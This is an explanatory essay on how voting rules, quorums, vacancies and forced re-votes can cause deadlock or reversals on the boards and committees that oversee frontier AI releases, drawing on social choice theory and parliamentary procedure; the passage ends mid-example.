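# Deadlock and stability in the boards that oversee frontier AI

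## What bodies oversee frontier AI, and how do they vote?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Inside or beside each company, a group has the job of checking what management does with the technology. Such a group counts as an oversight body if it has formal power to review, delay or stop the developer's decisions, or to choose the people who can. These bodies mostly decide by voting, and a badly chosen voting rule can leave a body with strong powers unable to use them.

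Shareholders own a company, a board of directors governs it, and a chief executive runs it from day to day. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and on a board of five, three votes are normally enough. A board committee is a smaller group of directors who do part of the board's work. For example, three of the five might review every new model. In a trust, trustees hold property for a stated purpose. If that property is a special class of voting shares, the trustees can choose a company's directors without having any claim on its profits. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit and whose directors must weigh that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests. The directors of such a company could vote 3–2 to hold back a profitable model and defend the choice as part of their duty.

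### The terms of a vote

Suppose that a body of five has to decide whether a company may release a new model.

| Term | Meaning | Example with five members |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | The number of yes votes a proposal needs to pass | With a quota of three, a 3–2 vote to hold the model back passes |
| Quorum | The number of members who must be present or in office before the body can act | With a quorum of three, two members alone in the room can decide nothing |
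| Blocking minority | The smallest group whose refusal stops a proposal: members minus quota, plus one | With a quota of four, two members can stop anything (5 − 4 + 1 = 2) |
| Deadlock | A state in which no available proposal can reach the quota, so the body makes no decision | The quota is four; three members want to hold the model and two want to release it |
| Default outcome | What happens if the body does not decide | The five stay split, and the company releases the model because nobody stopped it |
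| Reversal | A decision that a later vote of the same body undoes, with no new facts | The five vote 3–2 to hold on Monday and 3–2 to release on Friday |
| Forced re-vote | A new vote on a settled question that fewer than a majority can demand | Two members who lost on Monday put the model back on Friday's agenda |
| Forced replacement | The removal or non-renewal of members, or the rejection of candidates, at the demand of fewer than a majority | Two members can deny a colleague a second term |
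| Self-perpetuating body | A body whose sitting members choose their successors | One member leaves and the other four pick the fifth |
| Staggered terms | Terms that end in different years | One seat comes up each year, so changing three seats takes three rounds |

The formula for the blocking minority assumes that all five members attend. If the quota is three and only three members attend, any one of them can block (3 − 3 + 1 = 1), and an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Many company boards instead require a majority of the directors present. This is the default under Delaware corporate law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, provided that a majority of the whole board attends. On a board of five, three directors can therefore hold a valid meeting and two of them can decide. A company may set stricter numbers in its charter or bylaws. Delaware directors can also act without a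 meeting, by written consent, if all of them agree. The same five directors may need two, three or five votes for the same decision, depending on how many attend and whether they meet.

### Who can stop a release, and who can only advise

Many groups with "safety" in their names have no authority to stop anything. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action while doing so can still change the outcome, with accountability if they fail to. Warning, auditing and publishing a report do not meet this definition. The paper argues that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop are now held by different groups: companies build and decide, while independent evaluators can inspect and warn. The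 paper is a preprint that argues for a set of reforms, and its picture of the industry is more a judgment than a measurement, but its distinction between control and weaker forms of oversight is still the right way to classify these bodies.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to having a veto over releases. In September 2024, Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported that the company had given this board committee the power to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The committee started with four members under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and without the chief executive, Sam Altman, who had sat on its predecessor. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have less direct power, since they elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. For the other three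 developers, the best public guide is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), which compares twelve companies' safety policies. It found several internal councils at Google DeepMind, a leadership team with a role in decisions at Meta, and no board-level or outside oversight body in xAI's policy.

| Developer or scheme | Body | Size | Who appoints and removes members | Power over a release |
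|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Four at its start in 2024 | OpenAI's board | Can delay it |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Up to five trustees | Sitting trustees choose new ones | No direct stop; can replace a majority of the directors |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, among them the AGI Safety Council | Its framework sets none | Management | Review and recommend |
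| Meta | A leadership team; no board committee in its framework | Its framework sets none | Management | Management decides |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | None in its framework | – | – | Management decides |
| White House accord | An independent board committee at each signatory | Left to the company | The company's board | Oversees audits and fixes; no stated power to stop |
| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator | Left to the company | The company hires it | Assesses and reports |
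| European Union | AI Board | 27, one per member state | Each member state | Advises |

Two of these developers have a controlling shareholder. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Either man can change the directors from whom any future committee would come. (Meta's well-known Oversight Board rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram and has no say over AI models.)

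A committee's formal power to stop a model may also have little to do with how a company stops one in practice. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, traced the delay to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar." Beaumont does not mention a committee vote. The committee may have asked for the delay, approved it or merely heard about it, so the episode is little evidence of whether its power works. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it.

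They also want every consequential decision to have a named owner, so that responsibility isn't lost in a committee. This is awkward to ask of a voting body, because it is unclear who owns a 3–2 decision. Publishing a roll call would partly meet this demand, since each member would then answer for their own vote.

The EU's AI Board is the only public body on the list and the only one whose voting rules derive from a statute. Under Article 65 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, each member state designates one representative for a three-year term, renewable once. The European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer, and the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, attends without a vote. The representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, which is 18 of 27, so ten states can block them. The Act leaves the details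 of all other votes to those rules. The power to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model lies with the Commission, so it could still act if the Board deadlocked.

### How twelve safety frameworks scored on board oversight

After the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and handle catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework scores 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, and 25% if it covers it partially with few details. The higher scores are 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher first scored the governance criteria,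 and two others then checked all scores for consistency.

Board-level oversight makes up a fifth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so it can change a company's overall result by at most five percentage points. Half of the oversight score is for a board committee that oversees decisions about risk, and half is for a governing body outside the board.

For having a board risk committee, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90%, Anthropic 25%, Microsoft and Magic 10%, and the remaining seven companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, 0%. The study concludes that only three of the twelve companies have board-level risk committee oversight. That count is generous because it includes Anthropic, which, according to the study, has no designated risk committee and earned its 25% because the full board approves changes to the policy and receives reports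 on capabilities and safeguards. On a strict count, only OpenAI and Naver have such a committee, and only OpenAI is a leading model builder.

On the other half, Anthropic scored 75% for its trust, Google DeepMind scored 10% for a vague reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and the other ten companies scored zero. With the two halves combined, Anthropic scores 50%, OpenAI and Naver score 45%, and no other company scores above 5%. A company with both OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust would score 83%, but none has both.

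These marks grade only written frameworks, so Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with good internal practice and a thin framework will look worse than it is, while one that ignores its own well-written framework will look better. Meta's board has had an audit and risk oversight committee for years, yet the company scored 0% because its framework describes no role for the board in these decisions. xAI is an example of the opposite problem, since it released its model Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised.

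A larger gap for the study of deadlock is that none of the governance criteria covers quotas, quorums or ties. A company could therefore score 90% even if its committee could never reach a majority.

### What has changed since

The study scores version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with a third version, which the scores do not reflect. The new version dropped the promise to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell short. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining the change at length in public.

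On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* (IANS) lists the accord's four layers. Each company is to run internal controls on its models during training and deployment, empower an internal team to check that the controls work, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. It is also to designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the process, receive the internal and external auditors' reports, and ensure that the company addresses the problems they find.

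If the signatories keep their promise, Google, Meta and xAI will have something in place where they scored zero, and Anthropic will have a committee alongside its trust. But the promise is weak. The accord is voluntary, and Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties, supervising agency or named auditors. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting without signing.

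On 3 December 2026 the White House added dates to the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December. The commitment on board committees is softer, and would score lower in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, because each company "will aim to" have a committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance.

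The reported terms don't set the committee's size, quorum or required majority, or give it power to hold back a model. The auditor fits Rosenbacke and colleagues' general description of outsiders, who can look and warn. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't name anyone or explain how it would operate. A committee of ten could split 5–5.

### Two ways to fail

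A body can have every power it needs and still fail because it cannot reach a decision. In the committee of five with a quota of four, suppose three members want to hold a model back and two want to release it. Neither side has four votes, so the default outcome applies. If the company needs the committee's approval, the model is not released. If the committee only has the power to delay a release, as at OpenAI, management's decision stands and the model is released against the majority's wishes. Rosenbacke and colleagues admire the roll call before a rocket launch, in which a single "no-go" holds the rocket. That rule is safe because the rocket stays on the ground when people disagree. If a committee had to be unanimous to delay a release, a single member could allow the release by voting against the delay.

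The other failure is a decision that does not last. The five vote 3–2 to hold the model, one member has second thoughts or leaves, and a week later they vote 3–2 to release it, though nobody has learned anything new. The harm is lopsided because a company can release a held model at any time but cannot fully take back a released one, especially if outsiders have downloaded the weights (the numbers that make up the model). Members who want a release need to win only one vote if they can keep bringing the question back.

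## When does a voting rule cause deadlock or reversals?

A 3–2 decision on a board of five lasts only while all three members of the majority stand by it. Requiring more votes makes decisions harder to reverse, but also lets a smaller group stop the board from deciding.

On a board of n members where a decision needs q votes, the blocking minority is n − q + 1 members. If a decision passes with exactly q votes in favour and n − q against, reversing it also takes q votes. The n − q members who lost can supply some of these, so 2q − n of the decision's supporters have to change sides. Raising the quota by one vote therefore makes the blocking minority one member smaller and means two more supporters have to change sides to reverse a decision.

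| Members | Quota | Blocking minority | Members who must change sides to undo a narrow decision | Splits in which neither side has the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | None |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | None |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4–3 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4–3 and 5–2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 | All except 7–0 |

These figures apply when everyone votes and undoing a decision takes as many votes as adopting it. Requiring five votes out of seven seems like a good compromise, since it takes three members to block a decision and three changes of mind to undo one. But every 4–3 split becomes a deadlock, and seven careful people might split that way on a hard case about a dangerous model. If decisions must be unanimous, a single member can block anything, however large the body is.

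### Empty seats

A vacancy can change these numbers without anyone amending the rules. On a board of five with a quota of three, one empty seat leaves four members, who can split 2–2. A decision still needs three votes, whether the rule requires a majority of all seats or of the members in office. With two empty seats, a majority of all seats requires all three remaining members to agree, so any one of them can block a decision, while a majority of the members in office requires only two votes.

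The gap widens as the quota rises. The next table compares two rules for a seven-seat body. One always requires five votes, and the other requires two-thirds of the members in office.

| Members in office | Blocking minority if five votes are always necessary | Votes necessary under the two-thirds rule | Blocking minority under the two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
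| 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | The body cannot act | 3 | 2 |

When the number of votes needed is based on all seats, an empty seat has the same effect as a permanent no vote. Anyone who prefers what happens when a motion fails then has a reason to leave seats empty or to resign. If a safety committee's only power is to delay releases, the company could stop it from using that power by being slow to fill vacancies. Basing the number on members in office removes that incentive, but then three remaining members of a seven-seat body could decide everything by 2–1. A quorum prevents this but brings back the risk that the body cannot act.

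### When every option loses to another

So far each vote has been between two options. With three options, a committee can keep switching from one to another without settling, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a three-member committee decides by simple majority whether to release a model to everyone, release it only to selected customers, or delay its release.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
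|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Release | Restricted release | Delay |
| Ben | Restricted release | Delay | Release |
| Chloe | Delay | Release | Restricted release |

There is a case for Chloe's ranking, though it may look odd. She wants more testing, but if the model has to be released anyway, she would rather let independent researchers examine it than give it to a few favoured customers.

Release beats restricted release 2–1, with votes from Ana and Chloe. Restricted release beats delay 2–1, with votes from Ana and Ben. But delay beats release 2–1, with votes from Ben and Chloe. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever option the committee chooses, two of its three members prefer the same alternative.

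The order of the votes therefore decides the outcome. If the chair first puts release against restricted release, release wins and then loses to delay. If the chair starts with restricted release against delay, restricted release wins and then loses to release. If members vote for what they prefer, the option that enters last always wins, so a chair who knows the three rankings can pick the result. If any member can reopen the question afterwards, the committee can move from delay to restricted release to release and back to delay.

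There would be no cycle if all three members placed the options on a single scale from closed to open and preferred whichever option lay closer to their own favourite point. Chloe's ranking doesn't fit this scale because she puts the middle option last. Members who differ only in how cautious they are should therefore avoid cycles, but those who also disagree about what makes a release dangerous may not. Finding out how often real committees cycle takes experiments.

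### How many options can a rule handle?

In 1979 the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura worked out when a voting rule is safe from cycles. This depends on how much the groups that can win a vote overlap. *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2008) defines a rule's Nakamura number as the smallest number of winning groups that can be chosen so that no one belongs to all of them.

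Under a quota rule that requires q of n members to agree, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up to a whole number. The smallest winning groups have q members, so each leaves out n − q. For k of these groups to have no common member, every one of the n members must be missing from at least one group. The k groups can leave out at most k × (n − q) members in total, so k must be at least n/(n − q). Under unanimity, the only winning group contains everyone, so winning groups always have a common member and the number is infinite.

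An option is unbeaten if no winning group would unanimously swap it for another. By Nakamura's theorem, as stated in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011), an unbeaten option exists for every possible set of members' rankings if and only if the number of options is finite and smaller than the Nakamura number. The theorem assumes only that no member's own preferences form a cycle.

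For a seven-member board with a simple majority of four, the number is 7/3, rounded up to 3, so the rule is safe with two options but not with three. With a quota of five, the number is 7/2, rounded up to 4, so the rule is always safe with three options.

A board of seven members that decides by four votes shows how a cycle can arise. Suppose members 1, 2, 3 and 4 prefer release to restricted release, members 1, 5, 6 and 7 prefer restricted release to delay, and members 2, 3, 5 and 6 prefer delay to release. Each preference has the four votes it needs, so the board's preferences form a cycle. No member has to hold a circular ranking, because nobody belongs to all three groups. The general proof in *Computability of simple games* (2007) builds a cycle from groups without a common member in much the same way.

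If the quota rises to five of the seven members, a cycle among three options would need three groups of at least five, one for each comparison. Each group leaves out at most two members, so the three together leave out at most six. At least one member must therefore belong to all three groups and prefer release to restricted release, restricted release to delay, and delay to release. Nobody with a consistent ranking can hold all three preferences, so at least one option is unbeaten. With a fourth option, such as release after an outside audit, an unbeaten option is no longer guaranteed, because four groups can leave out eight members, which is enough for each of the seven to be missing from at least one group.

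A two-thirds majority on the EU's AI Board is 18 of 27 members, which leaves out nine. The Nakamura number is therefore 27/9 = 3, so even a two-thirds rule allows a cycle among three options. Requiring 19 votes would raise the number to 4 (27/8, rounded up) and rule out such a cycle. A committee of four, the size at which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began, needs three votes for a majority. Its Nakamura number is also 4, so it cannot cycle among three options, but it can split 2–2.

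A body that wants protection from cycles has to accept that some splits will leave it without a decision. A rule is "strong" if, whenever a group is too small to win, the members outside it can win. Simple majority is strong on a body of odd size, since if three of seven members lose, the other four win. Kumabe and Mihara show that, unless a single member dictates every result, a rule that guarantees an unbeaten option among three or more options cannot be strong. A quota of five out of seven is not strong, because neither side of a four-to-three split can win.

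More than one option can be unbeaten. In a 4–3 split under a quota of five, release and delay are both unbeaten because neither has five votes against it, so whichever is already in place stays. The theorem rules out endless replacement, but it doesn't determine a choice between the two.

### Members who can each say no

Nakamura's result covers any rankings the members might have. George Tsebelis, a political scientist, studies which changes members can agree on once their positions are known. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he defines veto players as the people or bodies who must agree before the status quo can change. A change is possible only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of possible changes or leave it the same, but can't enlarge it.

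Suppose policies on access to a model run from 0 (only the company can use it) to 10 (anyone can download the weights). The current policy is at 8, and each board member prefers whichever policy is closer to their own favourite point.

| Favourite points of the members with a veto | Changes that all of them prefer to the current policy |
|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | Anything between 0 and 8 |
| 2 and 7 | Anything between 6 and 8 |
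| 2, 4 and 7 | Anything between 6 and 8 |
| 2, 7 and 9 | None |

The further apart the members are, the fewer changes they will all accept. The number of vetoes predicts deadlock less reliably. If the members at 2 and 7 already have vetoes, giving one to the member at 4 makes no difference, because any change those two accept also suits everyone between them. Tsebelis calls such a member "absorbed". Giving a veto to the member at 9 freezes the policy, because that member wants more openness and the others want less. A body worried about deadlock should therefore care more about its most extreme members than about its size.

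The result depends on who proposes a policy as well as on who can veto it. *Veto Players* (2013), a textbook chapter, points out that more exact predictions require knowing who makes the proposals and who responds to them. If the members at 2 and 7 hold vetoes, the member at 2 would propose a policy just above 6, while the member at 7 would propose 7.

Under simple majority, no one on a board of five has a veto, since any three members can pass a decision. But Tsebelis shows that vetoes can arise without any change in the rules. He compares a parliament of five equal parties, in which any three can pass a law, with one in which three of the parties have formed a stable coalition. Each coalition party can stop a law by refusing to support it, so fewer changes are possible. Similarly, if three directors promised to vote only as a bloc, they would control the board, and each of them could block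 any decision.

Tsebelis's main real-world example is a move away from vetoes. Until the Single European Act of 1987, the governments of what is now the EU decided by unanimity in the Council of Ministers, so each had a veto. The Act introduced qualified majorities, and Tsebelis credits the change with hundreds of new laws and the completion of the single market within five years. The new voting rule probably helped a great deal, but the governments signed the Act because they already wanted a single market. The example therefore doesn't show how much of the progress came from the rule and how much from this new purpose.

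For Tsebelis, whether stability is good or bad depends on whether one likes the status quo. On an oversight body, extra vetoes favour caution only if the model stays in the company by default.

### How a board can keep a policy that nobody likes

*Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) shows how a board can get stuck even when it has an odd number of members and chooses between two options by simple majority. In the paper's model, directors knowingly vote to keep a policy that they all think is worse than the available alternative, because they expect to disagree later. An earlier draft described it as the policy that all directors think is the worst. The published claim is narrower because each vote in the model involves only two policies.

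The model has more than two directors, who vote at two dates. At each date there is a policy in place and one alternative, which replaces it if more than half of the directors vote for the change. All directors agree on each policy's value, which is between 0 and 1. Policies also come in types, and a director whose favourite type is in place receives an additional private benefit, b. At each date the alternative has a probability p of being any given director's favourite type. Directors multiply their second-date payoff by δ, which can exceed 1 if that date stands for a longer period. The board is "diverse", meaning that no majority shares a favourite type.

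At the second date, directors have no later votes to consider, and at most a minority has a private reason to favour either policy. The deciding vote therefore belongs to a director who compares only the policies' values, so a diverse board chooses the better policy, as it would if it voted only once.

At the first date, directors know that if their favourite type of policy turns up later, it will win only if its value is higher than that of the policy then in place. A good policy today would therefore be harder for a director's favourite to beat than a bad one.

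Suppose a board of three has a chief executive with a value of 0.2 and can hire a candidate with a value of 0.8, and neither is any director's favourite type. Let p = 0.3, b = 4 and δ = 2. Each director then makes the following calculation.

| | Keep the current chief executive (0.2) | Hire the candidate (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the first date | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Expected value at the second date | 0.52 | 0.82 |
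| Expected private benefit at the second date | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Total, with the second date counted twice | 3.16 | 2.92 |

The expected value at the second date is that of the better of two people, the incumbent chief executive, whose value is v, and a new candidate, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This comes to (1 + v²)/2. A director gets the private benefit only if the new candidate is both better than the incumbent and the director's favourite type, so the expected benefit is (1 − v) × p × b. All three directors make the same calculation and vote to keep the worse chief executive.

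In general, a diverse board keeps a policy of value v₀ and rejects a better one of value v₁ whenever

pb ≥ 1/δ + (v₀ + v₁)/2.

In the example, pb is 1.2 and the right-hand side is 1.0. Stronger private tastes and greater concern for the future make deadlock more likely. A very good alternative makes deadlock less likely, because directors give up too much by rejecting it.

The same inequality also leads directors to make the opposite mistake. If the good chief executive is already in place and the bad one is the alternative, they vote for the bad one, who will be easier to replace. The board reverses its choice without learning anything new about the chief executive. Donaldson and colleagues call this "anti-deadlock". They suggest that supermajorities and other obstacles to change could help, which is another reason for a higher quota, although the same obstacles protect a bad incumbent.

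Deadlock disappears if a majority of directors shares a favourite type. Those directors know they will get their way later, so they have no reason to keep a bad policy in place now, but they will impose their taste on everyone else. Shareholders, who care only about value, do better with a diverse board when directors' private tastes are weak, and can do better with an aligned majority when those tastes are strong.

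Letting sitting directors choose some of their successors can have a similar effect, because a director who expects to gain allies has less need to block. This supports self-perpetuating bodies only to a limited extent, because under certain conditions shareholders in the model do best by giving directors just enough power over appointments to prevent deadlock and keeping the rest themselves.

### Would this happen on a body that reviews AI releases?

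The private benefits in the model have to be very large. A board of N directors has N possible favourite types, whose probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so p is at most 1/N. With the values in the example, the private benefit b has to be at least 3 for a board of three directors, which is three times the value of a perfect policy, and at least 7 for a board of seven. A longer horizon or poorer alternatives would lower the threshold, but directors with mild preferences won't behave like this.

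Members of an AI oversight body could have preferences that strong. Someone who fears a catastrophe and someone who thinks delay costs lives may each care far more about the general direction of policy than about the choice in front of them. Donaldson and colleagues show that b can equally represent a difference in tastes or a difference in beliefs about which policies will succeed. Their model holds those beliefs fixed, but a safety committee can order more tests, and b shrinks if the results bring its members' beliefs closer together.

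It is easier to assume that directors care about the future, since a body that reviews a new AI model every few months will hold many later votes. In the paper's model, shorter terms reduce deadlock, and a diverse board always chooses the better policy if δ is below 1/(pb), which is about 0.83 in the example. But according to a footnote in the paper, shorter terms help less when directors care about what happens after they leave, as people who join a safety body presumably do.

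The paper assumes that the alternatives change from one vote to the next, which is the assumption that fits model releases worst. It is reasonable for appointing a chief executive, since a strong candidate may take another job, and for appointing directors, a head of safety or an outside auditor. But the options for a finished model stay much the same from month to month until the company releases it. In the paper, a good policy is hard to replace because other directors like it, whereas a release is hard to undo even if everyone regrets it.

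For decisions about releases, the better guide may be an earlier model by Dziuda and Loeper (2016), which Donaldson and colleagues contrast with their own. In the earlier model, the same two policies are available at every date, voters' preferences change, and each voter has a veto. A voter may refuse a change she currently favors because she fears the others will later refuse to reverse it. A cautious board member could thus vote against releasing an AI model she considers safe if she expects to need her colleagues' consent to withdraw it. This kind of deadlock depends on vetoes and on the default outcome, unlike the kind in *Deadlock on the Board*, which needs neither.

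Both accounts leave out deals between directors. If three directors all think the chief executive is bad, they could agree to replace him now and to give each other's candidates a fair hearing later. Donaldson and colleagues assume that directors cannot make such promises binding, which is often realistic. But on a small committee whose members will work together for years, even an informal promise may be quite reliable.

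Real boards do get stuck. In a 2014 survey that the paper cites, 67% of directors reported being unable to decide some issues, and 30% had seen a dispute that threatened the company's survival. During Uber's 2017 search for a chief executive, Bloomberg reported that some people believed Travis Kalanick, the ousted founder and still a director, would prefer a weak successor because that would make it easier for him to return. This matches the mechanism well, but it is only other people's interpretation of his motives.

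The broader evidence is indirect, since companies rarely publish how their directors voted. Several studies the paper cites find that companies with more diverse boards change their policies less. Donaldson and colleagues accept that resentment between directors could produce the same pattern. A finding that diversity slows boards down more when directors have longer left to serve would favor their explanation over resentment, and they present this as a prediction for others to test.

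## What happens if a minority can force another vote?

Two members of a five-member board who lose a 3–2 vote to hold back a model cannot overturn the decision by themselves, but the rules may let them keep it from becoming final. They may be able to reopen the question and make the board vote again, which gives them another chance to win, or to postpone a vote they expect to lose. If a decision needs four votes, they can also withhold the fourth, so that the board has to keep voting until somebody gives in.

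### What repetition does to a close decision

Suppose the board has voted to hold the model, and each new vote has a 10% chance of flipping the result. The probability that the hold survives is 0.9 after one new vote and 0.9⁷, or 0.48, after seven. Seven new votes therefore give a 52% chance of at least one flip.

| Chance that one vote flips the result | After 3 votes | After 7 votes | After 12 votes |
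|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 13% | 22% |
| 10% | 27% | 52% | 72% |
| 20% | 49% | 79% | 93% |

A single flip is enough if it leads to a release, because the board can vote again on a delay but nobody can recall published weights. Other decisions can be undone in either direction, such as whether to require an outside audit of every model. If each vote on such a decision has a 10% chance of flipping the current result, the chance that the board ends up on the other side after seven votes is (1 − 0.8⁷)/2, or about 40%. That chance never rises above 50%, however often the board votes, whereas the chance of a release climbs towards 100%. Forced re-votes thus favour the outcome that nobody can undo, even if its supporters are no more persuasive than their opponents. They would also help members who wanted to destroy a model's weights. A release through the company's own website is less final,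 since the company can switch the service off, though it can't undo what customers have already done with the model.

The 52% figure assumes that the votes are independent, each with a 10% chance of flipping the result. If all five members attend every vote and their views are fixed, the result is the same 3–2 each time and the chance of a flip is zero. Most boards probably fall between these cases. Suppose half of all decisions rest on fixed views, while the other half depend on a wavering member and have a 20% chance of flipping at each vote. The average chance for a single vote is still 10%, but the chance of a flip within seven votes falls to 40%. Fatigue would raise that figure if members who kept winning eventually gave in to avoid another meeting.

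Absences can flip a result even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose the board decides by a majority of those present, with a quorum of three. The two members who want a release always attend, and each of the other three misses one meeting in ten. When exactly two of those three are away, release wins 2–1. The chance of this is 2.7% at any one meeting and 17% at least once in seven. But if the two members can choose when to call the vote, they can win on the first attempt by waiting for a day when exactly two of their opponents are away.

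### How Robert's Rules limit second votes

Writers on meeting procedure have long worried about temporary majorities like this one. The best-known American manual is *Robert's Rules of Order*, first published in 1876, and many councils, associations and boards have adopted it. A company's board can choose whether to follow it.

Under the basic rule, which the professional parliamentarian Cuesta quotes from the twelfth edition, members cannot bring substantially the same question back in the same session. The main exception is a motion to reconsider, which only someone who voted with the winning side can make. *Changing Course*, MRSC's guide for local governments in Washington State, explains that this restriction exists because unhappiness with the result is not a good reason to vote again. The table combines the guide with *Some Main and Unclassified Motions*, a chapter from an older edition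 of the manual.

| Motion | Who can make it | When | Votes necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsider, in a full assembly | A member who voted with the winning side | The same session, within about a day | A majority |
| Reconsider, in a committee | Any member who did not vote with the losing side | At any time, and any number of times | Two-thirds, under current rules |
| Rescind a decision | Any member | Until the decision has had an effect that the body cannot undo | A majority with advance notice; otherwise two-thirds, or a majority of the whole membership |
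| Renew a defeated motion | Any member | Any later session | The usual number |

A full assembly cannot reconsider the same question twice unless members have materially changed it in between. Even the first reconsideration needs a majority, so a minority can only ask for it. At each later session, however, a member can propose a defeated motion again or propose to rescind an adopted one. The Rules therefore mostly control how quickly the votes can follow one another. A persistent minority could get seven new votes in seven weeks on a board that meets weekly, but would need almost two years on one that meets quarterly. MRSC reports that some local governments in Washington limit these repeat votes by requiring a majority's consent before a defeated motion can return within a year.

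Members can get around the winning-side requirement by voting against their own view. The older edition recommends this to members who are outnumbered at a badly attended meeting. Suppose only five members of a nine-member board attend, and they favour release 3–2, although the full board would vote to hold. One of the two cautious members votes for release, then moves "to reconsider and have it entered on the minutes", and the other seconds the motion. This suspends the decision until another day, so that the absent members can attend. Nothing else in the manual comes as close to giving a minority the right to postpone, since an ordinary postponement requires a majority. If the minority abuses the motion to delay an urgent decision past its deadline, the majority can schedule an extra meeting before then.

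Neither edition allows a body to reconsider or rescind a decision once it has had an effect that the body cannot undo. MRSC gives the example of a city that wanted to cancel a payment after the cheque had gone out. At an AI company, opponents of a hold can therefore challenge it at every later meeting, while opponents of a release have only until the company publishes the weights. If the company publishes them an hour after the vote, those opponents have almost no time to ask for another.

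*Reed's Parliamentary Rules* favored a stricter limit than the current manual's committee rule. Members would have to ask for reconsideration on the same day, before the assembly had acted on its decision, because a longer window would invite abuse. But a body can also make its decisions too hard to reopen. In the US Congress, the winners commonly move to reconsider an important bill as soon as it passes and then kill their own motion, so that nobody else can reopen the vote. LegiSource's *Reconsideration of a Previous Vote*, from the legal staff of Colorado's legislature, warns that locking in a vote like this can "completely shackle the body to a position it may later regret."

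A minority can also simply obstruct business. The older edition warns that two members could practically stop a body that has only short sessions by constantly raising points of order, appealing against the chair's rulings and demanding recounts. Its remedy is for the chair to ignore them. That works if the chair is fair, but a chair who sides with management could treat a serious safety objection as time-wasting.

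A minority can sometimes postpone a vote by staying away. On a board of five with a quorum of four, any two members can prevent a meeting. If a minority can postpone votes indefinitely, it can veto either release or caution, depending on what happens by default when no vote is held.

### Voting until somebody gives in

When neither side has the quota and every week without a decision hurts both, each side holds out in the hope that the other will yield first. Economists call this a war of attrition. *Conclave* (Kwiek, 2014) models a committee that must choose between two options and votes repeatedly until one of them has the required supermajority.

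*Voting as a War of Attrition* (Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos, 2019) presents a related model of committee voting and reports experiments on such committees. In the model, an option wins once few enough members still oppose it. A member who values winning at x and waits for a time t gets x − t if her side wins and −t if it loses. Members can end this loss by dropping their opposition, so those who care most tend to hold out longest.

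Suppose a board of seven must choose between two candidates for head of safety, Diaz and Evans. Four members prefer Diaz and will hold out for 1, 2, 3 and 10 weeks. Three prefer Evans and will hold out for 5, 6 and 9 weeks. Anyone who gives up will accept either candidate.

| Quota | When Diaz could win | When Evans could win | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | At once | Week 1 | Diaz, at once |
| 5 | Week 5 | Week 2 | Evans, in week 2 |
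| 6 | Week 6 | Week 3 | Evans, in week 3 |
| 7 | Week 9 | Week 10 | Diaz, in week 9 |

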